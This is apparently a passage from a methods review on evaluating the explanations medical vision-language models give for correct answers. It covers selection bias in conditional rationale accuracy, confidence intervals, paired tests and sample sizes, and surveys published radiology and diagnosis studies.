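A model's CRA covers only the cases it answered correctly, so two models' CRAs can cover different cases even when the models take the same test. A model that answers harder cases correctly is also scored on its explanations of those cases, which can lower its CRA.

Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 questions. Both get the same 60 right, Y also gets 30 harder ones right, and both get the last 10 wrong.

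| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rationales on the 60 cases both answered correctly | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| Sound rationales on the 30 harder cases | No correct answers | 15 (50%) |
| CRA | 54/60 = 90% | 72/90 = 80% |
| Joint accuracy | 54% | 72% |

Y explains the shared cases better than X and gives a correct answer with a sound rationale in 18 more cases. But Y's CRA is 10 points lower, so a hospital that chose by CRA alone would pick X.

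Clinical trials have the same problem when they measure quality of life in patients who may die. If a drug keeps the sickest patients alive, their poor health lowers the average among survivors, and the drug can look harmful. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that comparing survivors means comparing two different populations, and that the meaningful comparison is among patients who would survive under either treatment. Researchers can't directly observe who those patients are, because each patient gets only one treatment. Evaluators can run both models on every case, so they can see which cases both models answer correctly.

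Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive how far a score moves when it covers only correct answers. Applied to CRA, their formula is:

CRA − rationale accuracy over all cases = (joint accuracy − answer accuracy × rationale accuracy) / answer accuracy

The part in brackets is the covariance between a correct answer and a correct rationale, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any model. For MedGemma's BI-RADS results on the RSNA mammograms, the gap is (0.342 − 0.424 × 0.358) / 0.424, or about 45 percentage points.

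Pan and Pan found a much smaller gap in their own experiments, which measured faithfulness in language models. They changed one intermediate value in each arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and two of those gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

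### Comparing models on shared cases

The most direct remedy is to compare the models only on cases that both answered correctly. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this in a non-medical study that changed the order of the answer options and measured the share of each model's initially correct answers that stayed correct in all eight presentations. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 64.1%, while two versions of Jev, a model built for choosing among supplied options, scored 72–73%. But on the 487 questions that all eight models had initially answered correctly, Qwen scored 84.8% and the two Jev versions scored 85.0% and 84.4%. Qwen's apparent disadvantage had come from which questions it initially got right. GPT-6.1-sol, by contrast, kept a lead of 13 to 14 points over Jev on the shared questions.

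Shared cases are fewer and usually easier. Song and colleagues started with 1,700 questions, and the shared set was less than a third of them. In the example above, the shared comparison leaves out the 30 harder cases, where half of Y's rationales are unsound. A hospital would want to know about those unsound rationales before relying on Y for difficult patients.

The shared set also depends on which models are compared. Adding one weak model shrinks it for all the others. Comparing two models at a time avoids this, but then each pair has its own set of cases, and scores from different pairs don't form a ranking.

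Chance also affects which questions are in the shared set. Song and colleagues sent GLM-5.3-Flash the same questions eight times in the same order. Of the questions it answered correctly the first time, it answered 42.1% incorrectly at least once in the later runs. A second run would therefore have produced a noticeably different shared set.

These comparisons require the evaluator to ask for a rationale in every case. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, the prompt asked for a justification only when the model answered that an image was atypical. The set of explained images could therefore differ between models, and there are no explanations to grade for the rest.

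### Separating easy cases from hard ones

An evaluator can also report CRA separately by difficulty. Difficulty should be measured independently of the tested models, for example by the share of the *New England Journal* quiz's users who chose the right answer. If the evaluator instead calls a case hard because the tested models failed on it, the difficulty groups depend on the same results being compared.

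Stratifying shows where Y's low CRA comes from, but it can't compare the models on the hard cases, because X has no correct answers there. Even with enough correct answers from both models in every stratum, cases in the same stratum may still differ in ways that matter. When Pan and Pan sorted problems by the number of operations that could be edited, differences between the strata accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, while another measure of difficulty accounted for only 26.6%. Reweighting the correctly answered problems to match the full set's mix of operation counts removed 23–34% of the gap. Medical cases probably vary in more ways than arithmetic problems, so a single difficulty rating is unlikely to do better.

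Joint accuracy avoids the selection problem because it covers all 100 cases for both models, but it still mixes better answers with better rationales. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) describes the same weakness in trial outcomes that combine survival with health. Of Y's 18-point lead in joint accuracy, 15 points come from cases that only Y solved and 3 from better rationales on the cases both models solved. Every comparison should include the counts behind the scores because they show this breakdown.

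### Models that decline hard cases

A model can raise its CRA without improving any rationale by declining to answer some cases. If Y declines to answer the 40 cases outside the shared 60, its CRA rises from 80% to 95% (57/60), while its joint accuracy falls from 72% to 57%.

The fall in joint accuracy is visible only if the evaluator keeps the declined cases in the total. If the evaluator drops them as "not attempted", joint accuracy also becomes 57/60, and Y looks better on both scores.

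Declining to answer is sometimes right. A clinician may prefer no answer to a correct one with a misleading explanation, and Y's output would no longer mislead anyone on the 10 cases it used to get wrong. But whether a model should decline is separate from how well it explains its answers, so the results should report the number of declined cases separately.

### An interval for one score

A CRA based on a few dozen correct answers could easily have been different with other cases. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The sample size n is the number of correct answers, not the number of cases in the test.

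The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share. It works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For Y's 57 sound rationales out of 60, it runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, but a share cannot exceed 100%. If a model gives eight correct answers and all eight rationales are sound, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

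They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For GPT-4V's 109 sound rationales out of 169 correct answers, this gives an interval of 57.0% to 71.3%. For 57 out of 60, the interval is 86.3% to 98.3%, and for 8 out of 8, it is 67.6% to 100%. SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate the interval in one line of code.

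The interval reflects only random variation in the sampled cases and responses. It doesn't cover the choice of judge or the wording of the judge's prompt, which may matter more. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in two non-medical applications. Testing more cases doesn't fix this, because it narrows the interval around a score that still depends on one judge and one prompt. The correction for judge errors described earlier also adds uncertainty.

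### Testing the difference between two models

When two models answer the same cases, the evaluator should compare them case by case. Suppose the verdicts on the 60 shared cases are:

| | Y's rationale sound | Y's rationale unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **X's rationale sound** | 52 | 2 |
| **X's rationale unsound** | 5 | 1 |

McNemar's test uses only the 7 cases on which the models differ. If neither model explains better, each case is equally likely to favour X or Y, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 7 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 2, which is 45% of the time.

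This exact version of the test is too conservative with so few cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 16.4%) from the exact p-value and gives p = 0.29. Its false-positive rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. For larger numbers, a simple approximation is z = (b − c) / √(b + c), where b and c are the two counts of differing cases. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is beyond ±1.96.

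Y's lead on the shared cases could therefore easily be due to chance. No arrangement of the cases could make the difference between 57 and 54 significant. Even in the most favourable one, where Y is ahead in three cases and X in none, mid-p is 0.125.

The same test applies to joint accuracy over all 100 cases. Y alone succeeds in 20 cases (5 shared cases and 15 harder ones), and X alone succeeds in 2. This split gives p < 0.001, so the difference in joint accuracy is clear.

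McNemar's test can't compare the two full CRAs, 90% and 80%, because they have different but overlapping denominators. The closest standard problem is the comparison of two diagnostic tests by their positive predictive values, the share of positive results that are right. Each test has its own set of positive patients, and some patients belong to both sets. Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo (2024), in *Comparison of predictive values with paired samples*, give formulas for the difference. In their problem, a patient either has the disease or doesn't, whichever test is used, whereas one case can have a sound rationale from X and an unsound one from Y. Allowing for this changes the last term:

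variance of the difference = Pₓ(1 − Pₓ)/nₓ + Pᵧ(1 − Pᵧ)/nᵧ − 2S/(nₓnᵧ)

Here P is a model's CRA and n is its number of correct answers. Each rationale on the shared cases scores 1 if sound and 0 if not. Subtracting the model's CRA from this score gives a deviation, and S is the sum, over the shared cases, of the product of the two models' deviations. In the example, S is 0.7 and the standard error is 5.5 points. X leads by 10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 20.8. The interval includes zero, so even the misleading ranking by CRA could be due to chance.

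Comparing more models produces more chance findings. Nine models make 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally good, we would expect one or two pairs to differ "significantly" at the 5% level. Holm's correction adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. Chandrahas (2026) applied it in *evalci* to nine language models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A paired test might have separated some of those models, but only overall scores were available. Medical tests with graded rationales are far smaller, which makes gaps of the same size harder to detect.

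### Patients with several images

The methods so far treat every case as independent, but medical datasets often contain several images from one patient or several questions about one image. If a model misreads an unusual chest image when answering one question, it may misread it when answering the others, so four questions about that image provide less information than one question about each of four patients.

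Suppose a model gives 200 correct answers, four for each of 50 patients, and its CRA is 80%. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of ±5.5 points. If the four verdicts for each patient always agree, the effective sample size is 50 and the margin is ±11 points. Most datasets fall in between. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

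A bootstrap that resamples whole patients takes the grouping into account:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement until the sample has as many as the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each patient's images, with both models' answers and verdicts.
3. Recalculate both CRAs, the difference between them and joint accuracy.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

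Because each draw keeps the two models together, this also gives an interval for the difference between full CRAs without the formula above, but it needs a reasonable number of patients. In small simulated samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and that for grouped questions only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals wide enough.

### Several responses to the same case

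A VLM can give different answers and rationales when it is run on the same case again. *MARO* (2026) notes that language models' outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent this, and that the variation can change rankings. Running each case several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, collecting two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. More responses can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

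Repeated runs therefore can't replace more cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. Rerunning the test would show no variation, yet a different 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

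When a model answers each case several times, CRA can be calculated by pooling all the correct responses or by averaging the CRAs of individual cases, and the results can differ. Suppose a model answers one case correctly in all five runs, always with a sound rationale, and another case correctly only once, with an unsound rationale. Pooling gives 5/6, or 83%. Averaging gives 50%, because the second case's single correct answer, which may have been a guess, counts as much as the first case's five together. Pooling is the better default because it keeps joint accuracy equal to answer accuracy times CRA. The confidence interval must still come from resampling patients or cases, because responses to the same X-ray are not independent.

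### How many cases to collect

To distinguish a CRA of 80% from one of 90%, an evaluator needs about 200 correct answers from each model. This assumes independent samples, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Miller's formula then reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² = 196

Smaller differences quickly become expensive. Distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900 correct answers per model.

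Only correct answers count, so the number of cases depends on answer accuracy:

| Answer accuracy | Cases needed for about 200 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 223 |
| 80% | 250 |
| 60% | 334 |
| 40% | 500 |
| 20% | 1,000 |

The test must be large enough to yield enough correct answers from the less accurate model. Screening out cases that models can solve without the image increases the number of original questions needed. At MedQA-MM's accuracy and screening rate, 200 correct answers require about 750 cases that pass screening, drawn from about 3,300 original questions.

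A paired comparison, which uses only the cases both models answer correctly, needs fewer cases than an unpaired one. If the models' rationales get different verdicts in 20% of these shared cases, about 150 shared cases are enough to detect a 10-point difference in rationale accuracy. Two models that are each 80% accurate will both be correct on 60% to 80% of all cases, so the full test set needs between 188 and 250 cases. A small pilot can estimate the overlap and the rate of differing verdicts before anyone pays physicians to grade the full set.

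### Reporting checklist

- **Counts:** the total number of cases, the number in each of the four cells for every model, and the numbers of declined and unreadable responses.
- **Scores:** answer accuracy, CRA and joint accuracy, each with a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it.
- **Grading:** the rule for a correct rationale, when the evaluator fixed it, who or what judged, and the judge's error rates for each model.
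- **Shared cases:** how many there are, each model's CRA on them, and how many verdicts favoured each model.
- **Difficulty:** results by stratum, with the source of the difficulty ratings.
- **Grouping:** the number of patients as well as images and questions, and whether the intervals allow for it.
- **Runs:** the model version, prompt, settings and number of responses per case.
- **Comparisons:** every pair of models tested, including those without a significant difference, and any correction for multiple tests.

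## What published measurements show

Few published studies of medical VLMs give enough detail to calculate CRA. The GPT-4V quiz study does. The mammography results of Nam and colleagues also do, if the category an explanation names or implies counts as the rationale. Two other studies nearly do, because they grade some of the reasons behind correct answers. Most of the rest rate every response, right or wrong, or test findings and diagnoses with separate questions. Some of these results still limit the possible values of CRA, and they cover much newer models than GPT-4V.

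### Naming what is unusual about an image

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* reports one of the lowest scores. Its test set has 100 images of rare anatomical variants, such as a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one, and 100 images of typical anatomy. The researchers asked ten models from 2025 whether they saw anything atypical and, if so, what it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 atypical images, but its justification identified the variant in only 34.1% of those. None of the other nine models did better.

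Because "yes" was nearly most models' default answer, a different test on the same images better shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise. When the researchers asked specific questions, such as how many kidneys a scan showed, it answered 40.0% correctly for the atypical images, while three medical students averaged 83.0%. It therefore recognised only slightly more variants when asked directly than it named without a hint. Its low CRA probably comes mostly from "yes" answers about variants it hadn't recognised, and much less from bad descriptions of variants it had.

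GPT-5 judged the justifications from a prompt that contained the name of the variant and the model's text but not the image. It could check whether the text named the variant, but it couldn't check whether the other details were true, which makes the score too high. It would also have failed a justification that cited a different abnormality, even a real one, which makes the score too low. The researchers acknowledge that some images may contain such an abnormality.

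The researchers also wrote 70 clinical questions whose answers depend on the anatomy. For example, whether a single neonatal resuscitation team is enough for a delivery depends on how many fetuses the ultrasound shows. GPT-5 answered 88.6% correctly when the anatomy was atypical and 22.9% when it was typical. It tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right only for atypical anatomy. In several cases, the models justified the cautious choice with invented findings. With an atypical image, this produces a correct answer with a false rationale. The researchers read the reasoning informally and don't report how often this happened.

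### Reasons for rejecting the wrong options

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* comes closer to a full CRA, although its main measure covers only the reasons for rejecting wrong options. Four open models released in 2025 answered 108 questions from the Spanish residency exam and gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Llama-3.3-70B then compared the reasons with physicians' published commentaries. A reason passed if it matched the physician's, or if it was different but correct and sufficient. The number of flawed answers and the joint accuracy below follow from the published percentages:

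| Model | Correct answers | With at least one wrong reason | Share (95% interval) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 23 | 38% (27–51%) | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 15 | 19% (12–29%) | 59% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 11 | 15% (9–25%) | 56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 9 | 13% (7–24%) | 54% |

Conditional rationale accuracy (CRA) is 62% for Qwen3-8B, 81% for Qwen3-14B, 85% for MedGemma-27B and 87% for Gemma-3-27B. After correction for multiple comparisons, only Qwen3-8B's differences from the two 27-billion-parameter models are statistically significant. MedGemma-27B is Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, which made no detectable difference to the quality of the reasons. Gemma-3-27B has the highest CRA, but Qwen3-14B has the highest joint accuracy because it answered 12 more questions correctly.

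One question describes a former smoker whose fingertips have recently become clubbed (swollen and rounded). MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that it doesn't usually cause clubbing. In fact, fibrosis is a classic cause. The physician rejected it because the clubbing had appeared too suddenly.

The models' average confidence was nearly the same for correct answers with bad explanations as for those with sound ones, differing by between −0.004 and +0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital therefore could not have screened out the bad explanations by setting a confidence threshold.

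No physician checked the judge's grades, and the judge made a clear mistake on at least one question. An option about advanced diabetic kidney disease stated that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. Gemma-3-27B rejected the option because heavy loss is likely, which is also the physician's reason, but the judge marked that reason wrong for three of the four models. Correcting the grade would lower Gemma-3-27B's share from 13.4% to 11.9%, provided its other reasons on the question passed.

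Requiring a reason for every option lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on these questions from 77% to 62%. Its CRA of 87% was measured at the lower accuracy.

These results depend little on images. The two Qwen models and the judge don't accept images, and the researchers tested image use separately on 171 questions with pictures. Gemma-3-27B answered 67.8% of those correctly with the right picture, 69.6% with no picture and 67.3% with a picture from another question. The 13–38% range is therefore evidence of errors in medical reasoning about text, and a CRA that also covered image descriptions could be much lower.

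### Errors in individual steps

*Medical thinking with multiple images* covers image descriptions. Its 720 test cases come from a European collection of radiology teaching cases and average about eight images each. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of the steps (21.8%). Of these, 34 (77%) involved a missed or misread image finding, and 10 involved faulty reasoning. The experts agreed closely on which steps were factual (kappa 0.82).

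The main account of this check doesn't name the model that wrote the steps, and it combines correct and wrong answers. A larger automatic check, with GPT-5 as the judge, separates them. It covered all the test cases for GPT-5 and 100 cases for each of the other models:

| Model (all from 2025) | Factual steps, correct answers | Factual steps, wrong answers | Errors behind correct answers that involve the image |
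|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 63.6% | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 76.5% | 54.2% | 50% |
| MedGemma-27B | 75.8% | 54.9% | 55% |

Misread images were the most common kind of error behind correct answers for all three models, as they had been for GPT-4V.

The share of steps that are factual can't be converted into CRA, but it allows two rough estimates. GPT-5 wrote about nine steps per case. If its errors were scattered at random, about 23% of the explanations for its correct answers would be free of errors. The judge marked about 2.5 steps per case as critical to the diagnosis, and 95.9% of these were factual when the answer was correct. If only critical steps counted, about 90% of the explanations would pass. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would raise both estimates.

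The judge, GPT-5, may also have been too generous. It graded its own steps as well as the other models', and it was told to accept any reasonable analysis. Its prompt included the written findings, captions and discussion of each case but not the images. It still agreed closely with the two experts (kappa 0.84 and 0.70).

Another experiment in the study supports the conclusion that image reading is the main weakness. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 42 points when the model received an expert's written summary of the images, but fell by 7.0 to 9.5 points when it wrote its own descriptions and then used them. The 42-point gain may overstate the problem, since an expert who knows the diagnosis is likely to emphasise the findings that point to it. But the drop suggests that the model's descriptions contained enough errors to mislead it.

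### Radiologists' ratings in 2025 and 2026

Two studies of Japan's radiology board exam show how explanations changed from one generation of models to the next. The exam isn't publicly available online, so the models are less likely to have seen the questions in training.

In the first study, *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists rated four models' responses to 92 questions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had written which response. GPT-4 Turbo, first released in 2023, received a median rating of 2 from both radiologists. The other three models, all released in early 2025, received higher medians: 3 from both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 and 4.5 for OpenAI's o3, and 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

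The model with the most correct answers did not have the highest-rated explanations. On the full set of 233 questions, o3 scored 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, but both radiologists tended to rate Gemini's responses higher, and for one of them the difference was significant. Each rating covered the whole response, including any wrong answer, so the median ratings can't be converted into CRA.

The second study, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), used 94 questions from the 2025 exam. Two radiologists again rated the responses without knowing which model had written them, but this time they gave the image findings a separate rating. Miki and colleagues then examined every response whose average findings rating was 2.5 or lower.

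The published counts are for all responses, so they give only a range for CRA. GPT-5.1 gave 75 correct answers, and between 15 and 34 of them had poor findings ratings. If findings pass with an average rating above 2.5, its CRA for findings is therefore between 55% and 80%. The ranges for all four models are:

| Model | Released | Correct answers | Poor findings ratings | Possible CRA for findings |
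|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 70 | 35 | 50–84% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 75 | 34 | 55–80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75 | 27 | 64–89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 83 | 13 | 84–98% |

Gemini 3 Pro's lowest possible CRA for findings on this exam is above GPT-5.1's highest possible CRA, so Gemini 3 Pro scored higher no matter how the poor ratings were distributed. The ranges don't allow for sampling error, and the pass mark of 3 out of 5 is lenient.

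The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is the best evidence of change over time, because the same radiologists rated both models on the same questions. Comparisons between the two studies are less reliable because the exam years differ and only one radiologist contributed ratings to both.

On one question, all four models gave the correct answer, but their explanations differed greatly. The patient was a pregnant woman who had a cystic mass on her left ovary with a nodule on its wall, which could be a sign of cancer. The correct diagnosis was an endometriotic cyst, a benign growth, and two of five newly certified radiologists got it wrong. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't mention the nodule, and GPT-5.1 also placed the mass on the wrong side. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the nodule but didn't assess its appearance. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably harmless,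 citing its smooth edge, its appearance on a diffusion scan and the pregnancy.

Across the four models, 109 responses had poor findings ratings. The most common reason was an invented lesion (47 responses), followed by a real lesion with a wrong or inadequate description (37) and a missed lesion (22). In the other three, GPT-5.1 made no apparent attempt to interpret the images. Miki and colleagues note that a different prompt might have fixed some of GPT-5.1's failures to describe images.

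The ratings are broadly consistent with how much each model gained from the images. On the same 94 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 72 correctly without the images and 83 with them. GPT-5.1 went from 73 to 75, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 76 to 75.

Miki and colleagues caution that a model may have inferred some highly rated descriptions from the question text and been right by chance. The ratings of the findings also followed a similar pattern to the overall ratings, which took the answer into account, so the radiologists may not have judged the findings entirely independently of the answer.

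### Whether diagnoses are more accurate than findings

If models often reach the right diagnosis without seeing the evidence for it, they should do better on diagnoses than on findings. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *DrVD-Bench* and call it "overdiagnosis without understanding". They gave 19 models, released between late 2023 and April 2025, separate multiple-choice questions about lesions and diagnoses. For example, o3 answered 41% of the lesion questions and 48% of the diagnosis questions correctly.

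The pattern is less general than the name suggests. Twelve of the 19 models did better on diagnoses, but seven did better on lesions, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B (56% on lesions and 52% on diagnoses). The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 2 points. The two kinds of questions are also separate, so the lesion questions may simply have been harder, even though random guessing would score about 25% on both.

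In a more convincing test, Zhou and colleagues digitally erased lesions from CT scans and checked whether models noticed that they were missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16% and o3 scored 19%, both below chance, although they answered 71% and 52% of the CT diagnosis questions correctly. A later evaluation, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), found that models kept their answers after the lesions were removed. None of these scores measures whether a written explanation was correct.

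In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, reported the opposite order. They gave five models 198 radiology questions with images, in Chinese and English. Two radiologists then read the reasoning and decided together whether it identified the abnormality and whether it gave the right location:

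| Model | Correct answers | Abnormality identified | Location correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| Doubao | 74.7% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.7% | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.2% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Yuanbao | 63.6% | 68.2% | 84.8% |

Doubao and Yuanbao are chatbots from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, respectively. Liu and colleagues added Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, in September 2026. They tested the other four models between December 2025 and January 2026, so the publication date makes those results look newer than they are.

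Every model identified the abnormality slightly more often than it chose the right answer, as one would expect if finding the lesion is necessary for the diagnosis but not always sufficient. Given these totals, every model's CRA on this criterion alone could be as high as 100%, because all the missed abnormalities could be in cases the model answered wrongly. The lowest possible CRA is 86% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for Yuanbao.

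The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Liu and colleagues tested newer models and took both measurements from the same response, while Zhou and colleagues used separate questions. The radiologists' two criteria were also lenient, since a response could meet both and still describe a second lesion that wasn't there. Invented lesions were the most common reason for poor ratings in the Japanese study. Responses gave the correct location more often than they identified the abnormality, so the radiologists must have credited some for the right location without a correct identification. The radiologists also read the whole response, so a correct diagnosis might have made them more willing to accept a vague description.

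The two radiologists applied the criteria consistently. They independently graded 200 of the responses and agreed on at least 97.5% of the verdicts for each criterion. Gemini 3 Pro's results were also close to those on the Japanese exam. It identified the abnormality in 88.4% of responses in this study, and 86.2% of its responses on the Japanese exam avoided a poor findings rating.

### Hospital cases in which diagnosis and reasoning agree

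The best evidence against a large gap between answers and reasoning comes from a public hospital in South Africa. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten leading models from late 2025 the records of inpatients, including scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. For 300 cases, panels of two specialists wrote a reference diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. A jury of three language models then gave the diagnosis and the reasoning in each response separate scores from 1 to 5. The two scores were highly correlated (Spearman's rank correlation 0.85).

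The models had to propose a diagnosis without a list of options, so they couldn't use clues in the options and were much less likely to be right by luck. The cases also resemble clinical work more closely than exam questions do. CRA could therefore be higher when models diagnose patients from full records than in multiple-choice tests.

But a high correlation between reasoning and diagnosis scores doesn't mean that CRA is high. If the reasoning always scored one point below the diagnosis, the correlation would be perfect, even though the reasoning behind every correct diagnosis would be imperfect. The correlation also includes wrong diagnoses, which CRA excludes. In the radiology teaching cases, GPT-5's reasoning steps were factual much more often when its answer was right, but 15% of the steps behind correct answers contained errors.

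The scoring method probably raised the correlation too:

- **Reference:** The jury compared the reasoning with the panel's own. A model that reached the panel's diagnosis would usually cite similar evidence. A model that preferred another diagnosis would argue for it and lose marks on both scores, even if its reasoning was careful.
- **Judge:** The same jury scored both, so a halo effect could have pulled the two scores together.
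- **Images:** To imitate the jury's conditions, the researchers gave a separate human panel the reference and the model's output but no case information. The jury evidently worked without the scans and could not have checked a claim about a scan that the reference didn't mention.

The models received the radiologists' written reports along with the scans, so they could copy a finding from a report instead of reading the image. This left them much less opportunity to make the errors that dominate other studies. The reports improved their scores by about 6% on average. The study therefore suggests that correct reasoning tends to accompany correct diagnosis when a radiologist has already described the images, but it is weaker evidence about models that interpret the images themselves.

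The reference may also be wrong in places. Bassett and colleagues report that when senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the panels and the models disagreed most, the models' combined diagnoses outperformed the panels'. Where the panel was wrong, a model with the right diagnosis and sound reasoning would have scored badly on both, which would again have strengthened the correlation.

### Why the results can't form a ranking

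The table shows how each result relates to CRA:

| Study | Models | Cases and judge | Result | Relation to CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of ten from 2025 | 99 atypical images it flagged; GPT-5 without images | 34.1% of justifications named the variant | CRA for half of the test set |
| *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* | Four open models from 2025 | 60–79 correct answers per model; Llama-3.3-70B | 62–87% had no wrong reason for rejecting an option | CRA for part of the rationale, mostly about text |
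| *Medical thinking with multiple images* | GPT-5 (2025) | 3,903 steps behind correct answers; GPT-5 without images | 84.8% of steps were factual | Correct answers only, but counts steps |
| Hirano and colleagues | Four models, 2023 to early 2025 | 92 questions; two radiologists | Median ratings from 2 to 5 | Related, covers all answers |
| Miki and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three models from November 2025 | 94 questions; two radiologists | Poor findings ratings for 14–37% of responses | Related, gives a range for CRA |
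| Liu and colleagues | Five models from 2025 | 198 questions; two radiologists | 68–88% identified the abnormality | Related, gives a range for CRA |
| Zhou and colleagues | 19 models, 2023 to early 2025 | Separate questions; answer key | o3 scored 41% on lesions and 48% on diagnoses | Related, no rationales |
| Bassett and colleagues | Ten models from late 2025 | 300 patients; three language models | Correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis and reasoning | Related, covers all answers |

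These studies don't support a ranking of models, because comparing one model's CRA on one test with another model's on a different test would mostly compare the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's CRA, for example, was 34% for unusual anatomy and between 50% and 84% for findings on the Japanese exam. On the anatomy test, it could answer correctly by flagging almost everything, but its justification then had to name a rare variant. On the exam, it had to choose among five options, and its description of the image only had to avoid a poor rating.

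The scoring rules differ just as much. In the Spanish study, one wrong reason for rejecting an option fails the whole answer, whereas in the teaching cases an explanation with several errors still earns credit for each correct step. GPT-4V scored 64.5%, lower than Gemma-3-27B's 87%, but its score covers the whole explanation, while Gemma-3-27B's covers only its reasons for rejecting the other options.

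Comparisons within a study are safer, because the models answered the same questions and the same judges graded them. Gemini 3 Pro described images better than the OpenAI model in both the Japanese and the bilingual study. The two studies used different questions and radiologists, so together they are stronger evidence than either result alone, although they tested different versions of the OpenAI model (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2).

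The newest models in the table date from late 2025, so the scores may well understate what models released in the second half of 2026 can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 35 poor ratings for its findings, while Gemini 3 Pro, released eight months later, received 13 on the same questions. But newer models don't always describe images better. GPT-5.1, released in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro, answered five more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but received 34 poor ratings, only one fewer.
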